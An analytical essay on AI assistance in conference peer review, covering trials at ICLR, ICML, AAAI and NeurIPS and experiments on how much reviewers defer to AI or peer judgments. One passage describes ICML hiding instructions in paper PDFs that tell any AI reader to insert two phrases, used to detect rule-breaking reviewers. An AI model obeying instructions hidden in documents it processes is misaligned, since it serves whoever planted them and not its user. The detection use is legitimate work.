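The first large study suggested that AI made reviewers more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examined all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews of the same papers. Latona and colleagues then paired papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one of the two had an AI-assisted review. An AI-assisted review raised the acceptance rate by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 4.9 points for papers with borderline scores.

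These reviewers chose whether to use AI. Those who used it may have been busier, less expert or more generous than those who didn't, and comparing reviews of the same paper does not remove such differences.

### The ICML 2026 trial

ICML's organisers avoided this problem in 2026 by assigning the rules at random. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The strict policy banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive policy let them use the models to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest points for the review.

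Authors agreed to either policy for 16,877 papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the strict policy and left the rest under the permissive one.

| | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviation of papers' average scores | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
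| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated these reviews slightly higher. About half of the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim, Deng and colleagues adjusted for length. Scores and decisions hardly differed.

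The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. Of those who were willing to work under either policy and whose papers all allowed AI, 1,008 got the strict policy and 912 the permissive one. On 940 papers, at least one reviewer from each group wrote a report. Reviewers under the permissive policy scored these papers 0.002 points higher than those under the strict policy (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Their reviews were 199 characters longer, but the area chairs did not rate them higher.

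### How many reviewers followed the rules

Many reviewers broke the rules under both policies. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of strict-policy reviewers said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of permissive-policy reviewers reported at least one forbidden use. Those who admitted to questionable use often blamed their workload or said they did not know what was allowed.

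The detection program Pangram gave higher figures, classifying 63.0% of sampled reviews of permissive papers as wholly or partly AI-written, compared with 47.8% for strict papers. The share was 41.2% for papers that the organisers had randomly moved to the strict policy. Such software can flag a human review that an AI has only polished, so these figures don't measure how many reviewers took their opinions from an AI.

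The organisers' own check caught far fewer people. They hid instructions in the PDF of each strict-policy paper telling any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in its output. About 1.5% of strict-policy reviews contained both phrases, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers responsible. A journal that relied on this kind of check would greatly underestimate how much its reviewers use AI.

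In *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) say they find it surprising that the permissive policy had almost no effect on scores and decisions, and are "not quite sure" why. They note that rule-breaking cannot fully explain this, because the policy did increase AI use.

The increase in AI-assisted reviews was large enough to test the earlier finding from ICLR. ICML papers had about 3.8 reviews each, so a paper under the permissive policy received about 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews than a paper moved to the strict policy. If each of these had raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as Latona and colleagues found, the acceptance rate would have been about 2.6 points higher under the permissive policy. The rate was actually 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

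So the 2024 effect did not recur, at least not at its earlier size. Perhaps the reviewers who used AI at ICLR were already more generous. But the models had also changed by 2026, and ICML had told reviewers not to ask AI for judgments. The ICML results still allow for a smaller effect, with AI assistance raising a review's score by about 0.2 points on the six-point scale.

### What equal averages leave open

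Reviewers' errors can become correlated even when average scores stay the same. Suppose three reviewers are each equally likely to score a paper one point too high or too low. If their errors are independent, all three will err in the same direction on a quarter of papers. If they all copy an AI that is also one point too high or too low equally often, they will err in the same direction on every paper. The average score across the conference is the same in both cases.

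The acceptance rate is not much more informative. If correlated errors had increased the standard deviation of papers' average scores from 0.74 to 0.80, the share above a fixed cut-off would have risen from 27.0% to only about 28.5%, a change within the trial's margin of error. Many of the accepted papers could also have been different with almost no change in the rate.

If the AI tools were lenient, the average scores provide some evidence of how much reviewers relied on them. At ICLR 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored papers higher than human reviewers did, by the equivalent of roughly 1.7 points and 1 point, respectively, on ICML's scale. If the additional AI users at ICML had weighted such scores at 0.5, the average score would have been 0.11 to 0.18 points higher under the permissive policy. The actual difference was about 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.04.

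Reviewers therefore seem unlikely to have relied heavily on generous AI scores. However, they may have known that chatbot scores are too high and lowered them. That would remove the leniency but not the AI's mistakes about particular papers.

### The spread of papers' scores

The direct test would be whether reviewers of the same paper agreed more under the permissive policy. Kim, Deng and colleagues do not report this, but their results allow a rough estimate of agreement across the two policies. On the 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the confidence interval implies that the difference between the two groups' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.08. Half of its variance, or 0.58, belongs to each reviewer's private opinion. The variance that reviewers share is then

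0.72² − 0.58 / 3.8 ≈ 0.37

and the score correlation is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.58), or a little under 0.4. Human reviewers at ICLR 2026 had a correlation of only 0.18, but those scores came from before any discussion. ICML's are probably final scores, which reviewers could revise after reading each other's reports.

The spread of papers' average scores is an indirect way to compare the policies. If reviewers' errors became more correlated while each reviewer's scores stayed as spread out as before, the averages would vary more. With the variances just estimated, a rise of 0.1 in the correlation between reviewers' scores would increase the standard deviation of the averages from 0.74 to about 0.79.

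The standard deviation was slightly smaller under the permissive policy, at 0.72, but chance could explain a difference that small. Given the number of papers, the permissive policy might have narrowed the spread by up to about 0.05 or widened it by up to about 0.01. Widening it by 0.01 would correspond to a rise in correlation of only about 0.02.

This limit applies to the average pair of reviewers, and in most pairs at least one reviewer did not use AI. If Pangram's figures are right and reviewers chose independently, both reviews involved AI in 17% of pairs under the strict policy and 40% under the permissive one. If two AI users' scores had a correlation 0.1 higher than those of other pairs, the average correlation would have been only about 0.02 higher under the permissive policy, which the trial could not have detected.

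Anchoring also breaks the assumption that each reviewer's scores stay as spread out as before, because it shrinks the reviewer's private errors. The next table uses the earlier example of three reviewers and an AI, each with an error variance of 1, twice the variance of true quality.

| Reliance weight | Error correlation between reviewers | Standard deviation of papers' average scores | Typical gap between two reviewers' scores, compared with no AI |
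|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 25% |

At first the spread narrows, even though the errors are becoming correlated. It returns to its original width at the break-even weight and widens only after that. The slightly narrower spread at ICML is therefore consistent with either mild reliance or none. It is evidence that the policy did not push reviewers past the break-even point, but it does not show that their errors stayed independent. The spread could also have narrowed because AI help made reviewers avoid very high and very low scores, which would not make a panel more accurate.

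The gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper is a more sensitive measure, because it shrinks steadily as reviewers rely more on AI. ICML's organisers already have the scores needed to compare this gap under the two policies.

### Why the trial was a mild test of anchoring

The permissive policy barred reviewers from asking AI for its opinion of a paper, the use that matters most for error correlation. A reviewer who only asks a chatbot to explain a theorem or correct grammar may never see such an opinion. Some reviewers asked for opinions anyway. Among permissive-policy reviewers in the survey, 24.2% had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses. The policy did not mention using AI to check technical correctness, which 40.7% had done.

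The trial also compared more AI use with less, rather than AI use with none. Strict-policy reviewers wrote about four in ten of the reviews of permissive papers, and many reviewers of strict papers used AI.

Reviewers also used different tools. ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools that reviewers named, Claude for 22.6% and Gemini for 15.3%. If two reviewers who used AI on the same paper chose their tools independently, they would have used the same brand only a little over a third of the time, and even then they probably asked different questions. A journal that sends one official report to every reviewer creates a much stronger common influence, so the ICML results cannot show that such a report would be harmless.

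NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to remove some of this uncertainty. Participating reviewers use AI through a conference interface that logs every exchange. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a reviewer to work without AI, to use it freely, or to use it with more structured guidance. The logs could show whether a reviewer asked the AI for an opinion and then repeated it.

ICML has chosen the permissive policy for every paper in 2027. Agarwal and colleagues base this decision on the trial and on reviewers' broad support for limited AI assistance. The decision is reasonable because many reviewers ignored the ban, but ICML will have no strict-policy group for comparison while the tools are improving.

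### An official AI review at AAAI

The AAAI-26 conference tested official AI reviews rather than reviewers' own use of AI tools. The organisers used GPT-5 in a system that examined each paper in several stages, ran code to check its calculations and searched for related work. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

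AAAI reviewed papers in two phases. In the first, each paper received at least two human reviews and an AI review, and senior committee members read all the reviews when deciding which papers would continue. The remaining papers then received more human reviews, and their authors replied to all the reviews. Finally, the committee discussed the papers with access to the AI review.

Reviewers seem to have gained access to the other reviews when AAAI announced the first-phase rejections or when authors began to reply. First-phase reviewers had written their own reports by then. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* does not state whether reviewers who joined in the second phase could read the AI review before writing theirs. Even though the first reports were independent of the AI review, the decisions were not, because the AI's mistakes could still influence the senior members' choices and the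 final discussion.

Committee members who answered a survey tended to think the AI found different problems from human reviewers. 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Authors were less convinced of its value, with about 34% saying it raised important points that the human reviews had omitted and 38% saying it did not.

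Respondents, most of them authors, rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was the AI reviews' poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance.

A separate test with planted errors gave similar results. The system found 76% of errors in correctness but 45% of those about significance. It found 64% of all 783 errors, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single instruction. As in some of the earlier experiments, an AI planted the errors and another AI judged whether the reviews had found them.

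These answers suggest that the AI and the human reviewers had different weaknesses, as a journal would hope. But the answers are opinions about what a typical reviewer would notice, and nobody checked them against the errors that each paper's human reviewers missed.

### Why reviewers' own accounts are weak evidence

Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. These self-reports are a poor measure of anchoring. Reviewers who read the AI report before making up their minds have no earlier opinion to compare with their final one. Those who formed a view first may not notice a small shift, or may attribute it to having thought more carefully.

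Small shifts matter if most reviewers make them. If the 13.8% moved halfway towards the AI's view and everyone else ignored it, the average reliance weight would be 0.07. If everyone else also moved a fifth of the way without noticing, the average would be 0.24, but the survey answers would be the same.

The people who answered may also differ from those who did not. AAAI's committee had over 28,000 members, who returned 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews. At ICML, some reviewers did recognise the problem in their own work. One told Kim, Deng and colleagues that they had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Others had avoided AI because they wanted to reach their own conclusions. Laboratory experiments can measure such shifts in judgment without relying on people to notice them.

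Other venues have since limited what their AI reviews cover or who reads them. In July 2026, the machine-learning journal TMLR began adding one AI review, limited to the soundness of the work, to every submission. The language-technology conference EMNLP has experimented with AI reviews that only authors see, after they have replied to the human reviewers.

### Feedback on reviews already written

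ICLR's 2025 trial gave AI a narrower role, commenting on reviewers' reports. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided submissions into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a report, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated comments on it. These suggested making vague criticisms more detailed, pointed to passages the reviewer might have overlooked, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments.

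Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reports that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers selected for feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the others. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The feedback therefore mainly changed how reviewers explained their opinions. For example, one reviewer had criticised a paper for testing its method on only one kind of visual task. After the feedback, the reviewer kept the criticism and also asked how the method might work on other kinds.

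Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but an effect of up to about three percentage points remains possible.

Several features of this system made correlated errors unlikely. The AI was not given the reviewers' scores, and Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to suggest new criticisms. It also responded to each report separately, so two reviewers of the same paper usually received different comments. If the AI misread a passage, it could still have led several reviewers to drop the same valid objection. This was probably rare, because the system seldom challenged a reviewer's understanding and had to quote the paper before doing so.

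The trial's design would let researchers check whether the feedback introduced shared errors. If it did, reviewers' scores should be more correlated on papers where every reviewer received feedback than on papers where none did.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed the reviewers afterwards and found that they had mixed feelings about the system, weighing the gain in efficiency against concerns about fairness and accountability.

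### Better-rated reviews

Livaudais and Iourovitski ran a smaller study of whether people write better reviews with AI. The study, *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, was presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing. They collected reviews of 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning in 2024. Sixty people reviewed the manuscripts, and another 73 rated the reviews from 0 to 5.

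| AI tool | AI alone | AI and human |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Humans working alone scored 3.3, so all three combinations did better than either the person or the tool separately. But the raters' expectations had a large effect. Those who knew that AI might be involved gave an average of 3.0, while the others gave 3.7. That gap is larger than the lead two of the three combinations had over unaided humans. Livaudais and Iourovitski work for the company that makes Symby, the tool with the highest ratings.

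Even if individual reviews did improve, the raters did not judge whether reviews of the same manuscript repeated each other's mistakes.

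## How strongly people follow an AI's or another person's judgment

The conference trials compared rules about AI use, but none has yet reported how much weight reviewers gave to an AI's verdict. If three otherwise independent reviewers all give weight to the same AI verdict, their average score becomes less accurate than it would be without the AI once that weight passes a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 if the AI has the same error variance as one reviewer and 0.29 if it has twice as much.

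Estimates of the actual weight have to come from related experiments, in which reviewers received new evidence or saw other reviewers' scores, or people outside peer review received advice from an AI. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026) surveys randomised experiments in live peer review and describes causal research on the subject as limited.

### Reviewers' attachment to their own first scores

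Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, tested whether reviewers stay too close to their first scores after learning that they had seen the wrong results. They asked 108 PhD students and graduates in computer science to review the same invented paper, whose main result appeared in an animated figure. Half of the reviewers saw the working animation, while the rest saw only its first frame, which showed a much weaker result. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working figure and invited them to revise their scores. Reviewers had no reason to penalise the paper for the fault, since its authors hadn't caused it.

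If reviewers anchor on their first scores, the revised scores should remain below those of reviewers who saw the working figure from the start.

| Average score | Frozen figure | After revision | Working figure from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. The score for evidence closed the whole gap and the overall score about three-quarters of it, although only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score.

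However, the result for the overall score is weak. Before revision, a random reviewer who had seen the working figure had a 59% chance of giving a higher score than a random reviewer who had seen the frozen one, counting ties as half. After revision the chance was 50%, with a confidence interval from 40% to 61%. That interval includes the original 59%, so the trial cannot rule out strong anchoring. The evidence score is more informative, because the chance was 64% before revision and the upper limit of the interval after revision was 59%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small and that they used only one paper.

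The trial did not test anchoring on an AI report. Its reviewers could anchor only on their own earlier opinion, and they then learned a fact about the paper, whereas an AI report gives a second opinion that may be wrong. The two kinds of anchoring have opposite effects, since a reviewer who sticks to a first score will follow a later AI report less. If reviewers revise as freely as the evidence scores suggest, asking them for a first score will not keep their final score independent of the AI report.

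### Who speaks first in a discussion

Reviewers might also follow whoever opens the discussion of a paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 ICML 2020 papers that seemed borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, selected at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order.

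The requests worked, as the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average first score of 4.03 out of 6 in the favourable group and 2.76 in the unfavourable group. But the conference accepted 21% of the papers with a favourable opening and 25% of those with an unfavourable one. Herding would produce a difference in the opposite direction, and chance could explain this one. The confidence interval suggests that a favourable opening raised the acceptance rate by at most about one percentage point.

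Reviewers' scores still converged, with their standard deviation falling by about a fifth in both groups, from 1.1 to 0.9, while the average barely changed. If each reviewer moved towards the average of the others' scores, a fall of this size would mean they moved about 13% of the way with three reviewers per paper, or 15% with four. Reviewers had also read the authors' replies by then, which may have settled some disagreements without any reviewer deferring to another.

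The trial could not separate these explanations, because it changed only the order of speakers. All the reviewers had already written their own reports and could read everyone else's, so reviewers in both groups had the same opportunity to influence each other. An AI report that arrives before reviewers have formed a view is a different kind of influence. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite a study of medical care reviewers in which discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between different pairs, as would be expected if people came to share errors instead of correcting them.

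### How experiments measure the weight of advice

Psychologists usually measure influence in three steps, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows in a study of advice from several AIs. Participants give their own answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the *weight of advice* is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

This equals the reliance weight w, provided that the first answer is what the person would have submitted without any advice.

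*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI* (2021) separates whether people change their answers at all from how far they change them when they do. An average weight of 0.2 could mean that everyone moves a fifth of the way toward the advice, or that one person in five copies it and the rest ignore it. The formula also produces a huge ratio from a tiny revision when the advice is very close to the first answer, so experimenters often leave out such cases.

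### Grant reviewers who saw other scores

*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, comes closest to measuring w among expert reviewers. In the study, 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools scored 47 research proposals from 1 to 8. The experimenters then showed most reviewers an invented range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers, that lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own score.

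Reviewers changed their score in 47% of these reviews, usually by one point. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers saw no other scores but had the same chance to reconsider, nobody changed anything. The midpoint of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score. Reviewers who revised moved about 1.1 points, which is a weight of 0.4 on the invented midpoint. The average weight was about 0.19 when reviewers who did not move are included. This estimate is rough because reviewers could give only whole numbers.

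Teplitskiy and colleagues describe reviewers as moving too little toward the second opinion. In their model, a reviewer should give an equally accurate second opinion a weight of 0.5. But if an editor averages three reports and all three reviewers see the same second opinion, the best weight for each reviewer to give it is 0.25, so the small shift that reviewers made would be close to ideal.

Small revisions can still change who wins. The competition made its awards from the original scores, but only two of the six winners would still have won under the revised ones. The invented scores always disagreed with the reviewer's own, so real reviews would probably change the results less.

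### Forecasters who received AI advice

People outside peer review have given AI advice more weight than this. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants each made forecasts in 32 rounds and revised them after seeing advice. The average weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, so the two had about the same influence. In the 2021 study, people responded more to AI advice in three of the four tasks and more to human advice in the fourth, which was recognising sarcasm.

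Fitting a single weight to all rounds of the forecasting experiment gave higher figures, 0.55 for the personal AI and 0.65 for an "enterprise AI". Averaging the weights from each round counts every round equally, whereas a fitted weight usually depends most on rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 32 units towards advice that is 40 away. The average weight is 0.4, but the weight that best fits both rounds is 0.75. If this explains the difference, participants followed distant advice more closely. *Does More Advice Help* (2024) describes the opposite tendency, with people discounting advice that is far from their own opinion.

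The next table applies these weights to three reviewers who read the same AI report, using the earlier model with independent errors. Without AI, the panel's error variance is 0.333. The last column gives the largest error variance the AI could have, relative to one reviewer's, without its report making the panel less accurate.

| Source of the estimate | Weight | Panel's error variance, AI as noisy as one reviewer | Panel's error variance, AI twice as noisy | Noisiest AI the panel can tolerate |
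|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML reviewers, other reviewers' views | 0.15 | 0.263 | 0.286 | 4.1 |
| Grant reviewers, invented scores | 0.19 | 0.255 | 0.291 | 3.2 |
| Forecasters, personal AI (average) | 0.41 | 0.284 | 0.452 | 1.3 |
| Forecasters, human expert (average) | 0.44 | 0.298 | 0.492 | 1.2 |
| Forecasters, personal AI (fitted) | 0.55 | 0.370 | 0.673 | 0.9 |
| Forecasters, enterprise AI (fitted) | 0.65 | 0.463 | 0.886 | 0.7 |

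If journal reviewers treat an AI report as grant reviewers treated each other's scores, a shared report would help even if the AI were quite noisy, and the weight of 0.2 that *Fighting Fire with Fire* uses in its scenarios would be realistic. If they behave like the forecasters, the AI would have to be at least roughly as accurate as a reviewer for the report to help. The fitted weights are uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal AI and 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI.

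The difference between the two groups could come from the people or the task. Medical faculty had read a proposal in their own field and had expertise to defend, while the forecasters may have had little reason to prefer their first guess. The advice also differed. A range of scores alone gives a reviewer nothing to check, so a full AI report might persuade more people.

### Screeners who saw an AI's verdict and reasons

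In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to reviewing. With MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, they recruited 228 people to screen 48 health proposals. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, judges or other affiliates of MIT Solve, and most of the others were business students. They had two and a half minutes per proposal to decide whether it should go forward. They were randomly assigned to work alone, to see GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, or to see the recommendation with written reasons.

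| How often screeners agreed with the AI | Without seeing it | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended rejection (28 proposals) | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| AI recommended passing (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Screeners who could not see the recommendation disagreed with it 46% of the time. Showing it reduced disagreement by 19 percentage points, a relative reduction of 41%, and adding reasons increased the relative reduction to 46%. These percentages are similar to the forecasters' weights but measure something different. A small change of mind can reverse a yes-or-no decision, and many of these decisions were probably close calls after two and a half minutes.

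The AI recommended passing 42% of proposals, while unaided screeners passed about 69%. At those rates, they would have agreed 47% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 54% of the time, which is not much more. Most of the above-chance agreement in the other two columns therefore came from seeing the recommendation.

MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If all proposals with the same AI recommendation were alike, two unaided screeners would disagree on 42% of proposals and both side with the AI on 34%. Two screeners who read the AI's reasons would disagree on 35% and both side with the AI on 57%. Some of the AI's mistakes would then be accepted without the discussion that might have exposed them.

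*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), another account of the experiment, reports that, across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI still outperformed unaided screeners on average. This result is for individual decisions, and a panel can become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate.

### Judges and radiologists

Professionals making real decisions sometimes appear to be influenced very little by automated advice. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on judges who receive automated risk assessments and concludes that the assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Such a small effect could mean either that judges ignored the assessments or that the assessments mostly confirmed what the judges already thought.

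Radiologists are a closer parallel to peer reviewers because they also give expert opinions on complex evidence. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, whose experiments gave AI to radiologists and fact-checkers, with disappointing results.

People may have followed an AI's judgment even if their accuracy did not improve. If an AI has twice the error variance of one reader, a reader who gives it a weight of two-thirds will be as accurate as one who ignores it, because at that weight the benefit of a second opinion and the AI's extra noise cancel out. But if three such readers all gave the same AI that weight, the error variance of their average would be 0.93 times that of one reader, compared with 0.33 times if they ignored it. A journal that averages three reports would therefore lose most of the benefit of having three reviewers, even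 though a hospital that relies on one reader per scan would see no change in accuracy.

### Treating overlapping opinions as independent

People who combine an AI's opinion with their own may also overlook how much the two overlap. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' model, this leads to the wrong weight only when the AI and the reviewer differ in accuracy. If they are equally accurate, the best weight for the reviewer's own score is 0.5 at any level of overlap. A reviewer who neglects the overlap then still combines the scores correctly, but is too confident in the result. For example, if each score has an error variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined score has an error variance of 0.75, but the reviewer would expect 0.5. An editor who gives more weight to confident reviewers would then be misled.

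When the AI is noisier than the reviewer, ignoring the correlation between their errors makes the combined score less accurate than it could be. If the AI has twice the reviewer's error variance and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight for the AI's score is 0.18, but a reviewer who assumes independence will use 0.33. The reviewer's error variance then falls from 1 to 0.98 instead of 0.95, which loses about two-thirds of the possible reduction.

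The forecasting experiment provides limited evidence of how people weigh advice from two AIs. When participants saw both recommendations, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own forecast. When they saw only the enterprise AI's recommendation, they gave it 0.65, which implies that they treated it as 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, times as informative as their own forecast. The same calculation for the personal AI gives 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. If participants had treated all three forecasts as independent, they would have given their own a weight of 1/(1 + 1.86 + 1.22), or about 0.25, instead of 0.35.

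They kept more than that, perhaps because they recognised that the two AIs might share information, or because they were reluctant to give up their own view. The confidence intervals are wide, so the difference could also be due to chance. The total weight on AI was 0.65, the same as for the enterprise AI alone, so the second AI seems to have taken weight mainly from the first. If reviewers behave this way, an official AI report would partly replace the influence of their private chatbots. Gans expects sharing the report to help under that condition.

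### What makes people rely more or less

Expertise has had mixed effects on how strongly people follow another's judgment. In the grant experiment, the most highly cited tenth of reviewers were 27 percentage points less likely to revise their scores than the less-cited half. Women revised about 13 points more often than men, although their original scores were no further from those of other reviewers. The final scores therefore reflected more of the original opinions of men and highly cited reviewers. If reviewers responded to an AI report as they did to the invented scores, some would keep their own judgments nearly intact, while others would replace much of theirs with the AI's.

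Lane and colleagues, by contrast, found similar effects among experts and non-experts. Their experts had experience with MIT Solve but did not necessarily know the technology in a given proposal. Confidence may matter more than credentials. In Liu and colleagues' trial, reviewers with low confidence seemed to anchor more on their first scores, but each group had only 13 such reviewers.

The effect of GPT-4's written reasons on screeners depended on the criterion. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual ground, such as the lack of a prototype, reasons made little difference. When it rejected one on a matter of opinion, such as overall quality, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw reasons. Screeners can check whether a prototype exists more easily than they can test a fluent argument about quality. By the same logic, reviewers on a panel are less likely to adopt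 an AI's mistake when its report points to a faulty equation than when it argues that the paper lacks novelty.

Leaving out the AI's verdict, as *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes, might also reduce reliance on the AI. Lane and colleagues' experiment does not test this, since both AI conditions included a recommendation. However, a list of ten serious objections implies a verdict even if the AI never states one.

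Time probably matters too. Screeners who clicked around a proposal more were more likely to overrule the AI's factual objections, especially when they could read its reasons. It's unclear whether looking more closely led them to disagree or whether they looked more closely because they already disagreed. Journal reviewers usually spend hours on a paper, so they have more chance to catch the AI's mistakes, but a reviewer in a hurry may act much like a screener.

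The grant reviewers and the forecasters gave others' answers average weights of about 0.2 and 0.4, respectively, even though they had recorded their own answers first. Forming an opinion first is therefore not enough to keep the weight low. None of these experiments randomized the order, so they cannot show how much higher the weights would have been if the advice had come first.

Reviewers also respond differently to praise and criticism. In the grant experiment, they lowered 64% of very high scores after seeing worse ones, but raised only 24% of very low scores after seeing better ones. For middling scores, whether the other scores were better or worse made no significant difference. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts*, which covers two such experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, also found that negative information had more influence.

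Because of this asymmetry, even an unbiased AI can bias reviewers' scores. Suppose reviewers start two points above the AI's score as often as two points below it. If they give the AI a weight of 0.3 when it is more critical than they are and 0.1 when it is more generous, they move down by 0.6 points in the first case and up by 0.2 in the second, so scores fall by 0.2 points on average. Papers that divide opinion lose the most, because their enthusiastic reviewers move further toward the AI's score than their critics do.

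## How a journal could measure its own break-even point

Whether a journal gains by showing reviewers its AI report depends on four numbers: a reviewer's error variance (V), the AI's error variance (A), the correlation between their errors (q) and the weight reviewers give the report (w). No venue has published all four. A journal could estimate w from its own reviews within a year or so. The other three are harder to estimate because they require some measure of how good the papers were.

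### Comparing blind and exposed reviewers

*Fighting Fire with Fire* suggests randomised holdouts, in which some reviewers do not see the AI report. The journal would generate a report on every submission and randomly choose which papers' reviewers see it. All reviewers of a paper should be in the same group, so that the journal can compare pairs of reviewers who saw the report with pairs who did not. The AI should also score every paper, even if the journal keeps the scores hidden. The AAAI-26 conference gave every paper an AI review, so *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* has no comparison group without one and relies on what reviewers said about their own reactions.

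Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, use "silent deployment" to mean running an AI on a case without showing anyone its output. The silent cases show how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in a Wisconsin court, where a judge saw an automated bail recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% where the judge had. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and showing the recommendation removed about a fifth of the disagreements.

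Scores allow a similar calculation. Suppose blind reviewers give papers 0.30 points more, on average, for each extra point in the AI's hidden score, while exposed reviewers give 0.51 points more. If an exposed reviewer's score is a weighted average of their own estimate and the AI's, then

w = (exposed slope − blind slope) / (1 − blind slope)

which here is 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.3. The formula works whether the AI and the blind reviewers agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistakes. It does assume that reading the report leaves the reviewer's own estimate unchanged.

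Reviewers' private AI use would distort the result. In the ICML trial, Kim, Deng and colleagues found that 22.5% of reviewers banned from using a language model had used one anyway. If that share of a journal's blind reviewers consulted a tool that gave the same scores as the journal's AI, and relied on it as much as exposed reviewers did, a true weight of 0.40 would appear as 0.34.

Reliance may also change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. If people trust an AI more each time they use it, a trial that shows it on half of their cases will underestimate how much they rely on it when they see it on every case. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, others never, and starting or stopping it at staggered times for the rest. This makes the estimate noisier, and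 in their simulations of growing trust, the staggered design was more accurate overall only with at least 175 to 3,700 decision-makers, depending on how strongly trust builds up. Most journal reviewers see only a few papers a year, so a journal could reasonably randomise by paper and repeat the measurement later.

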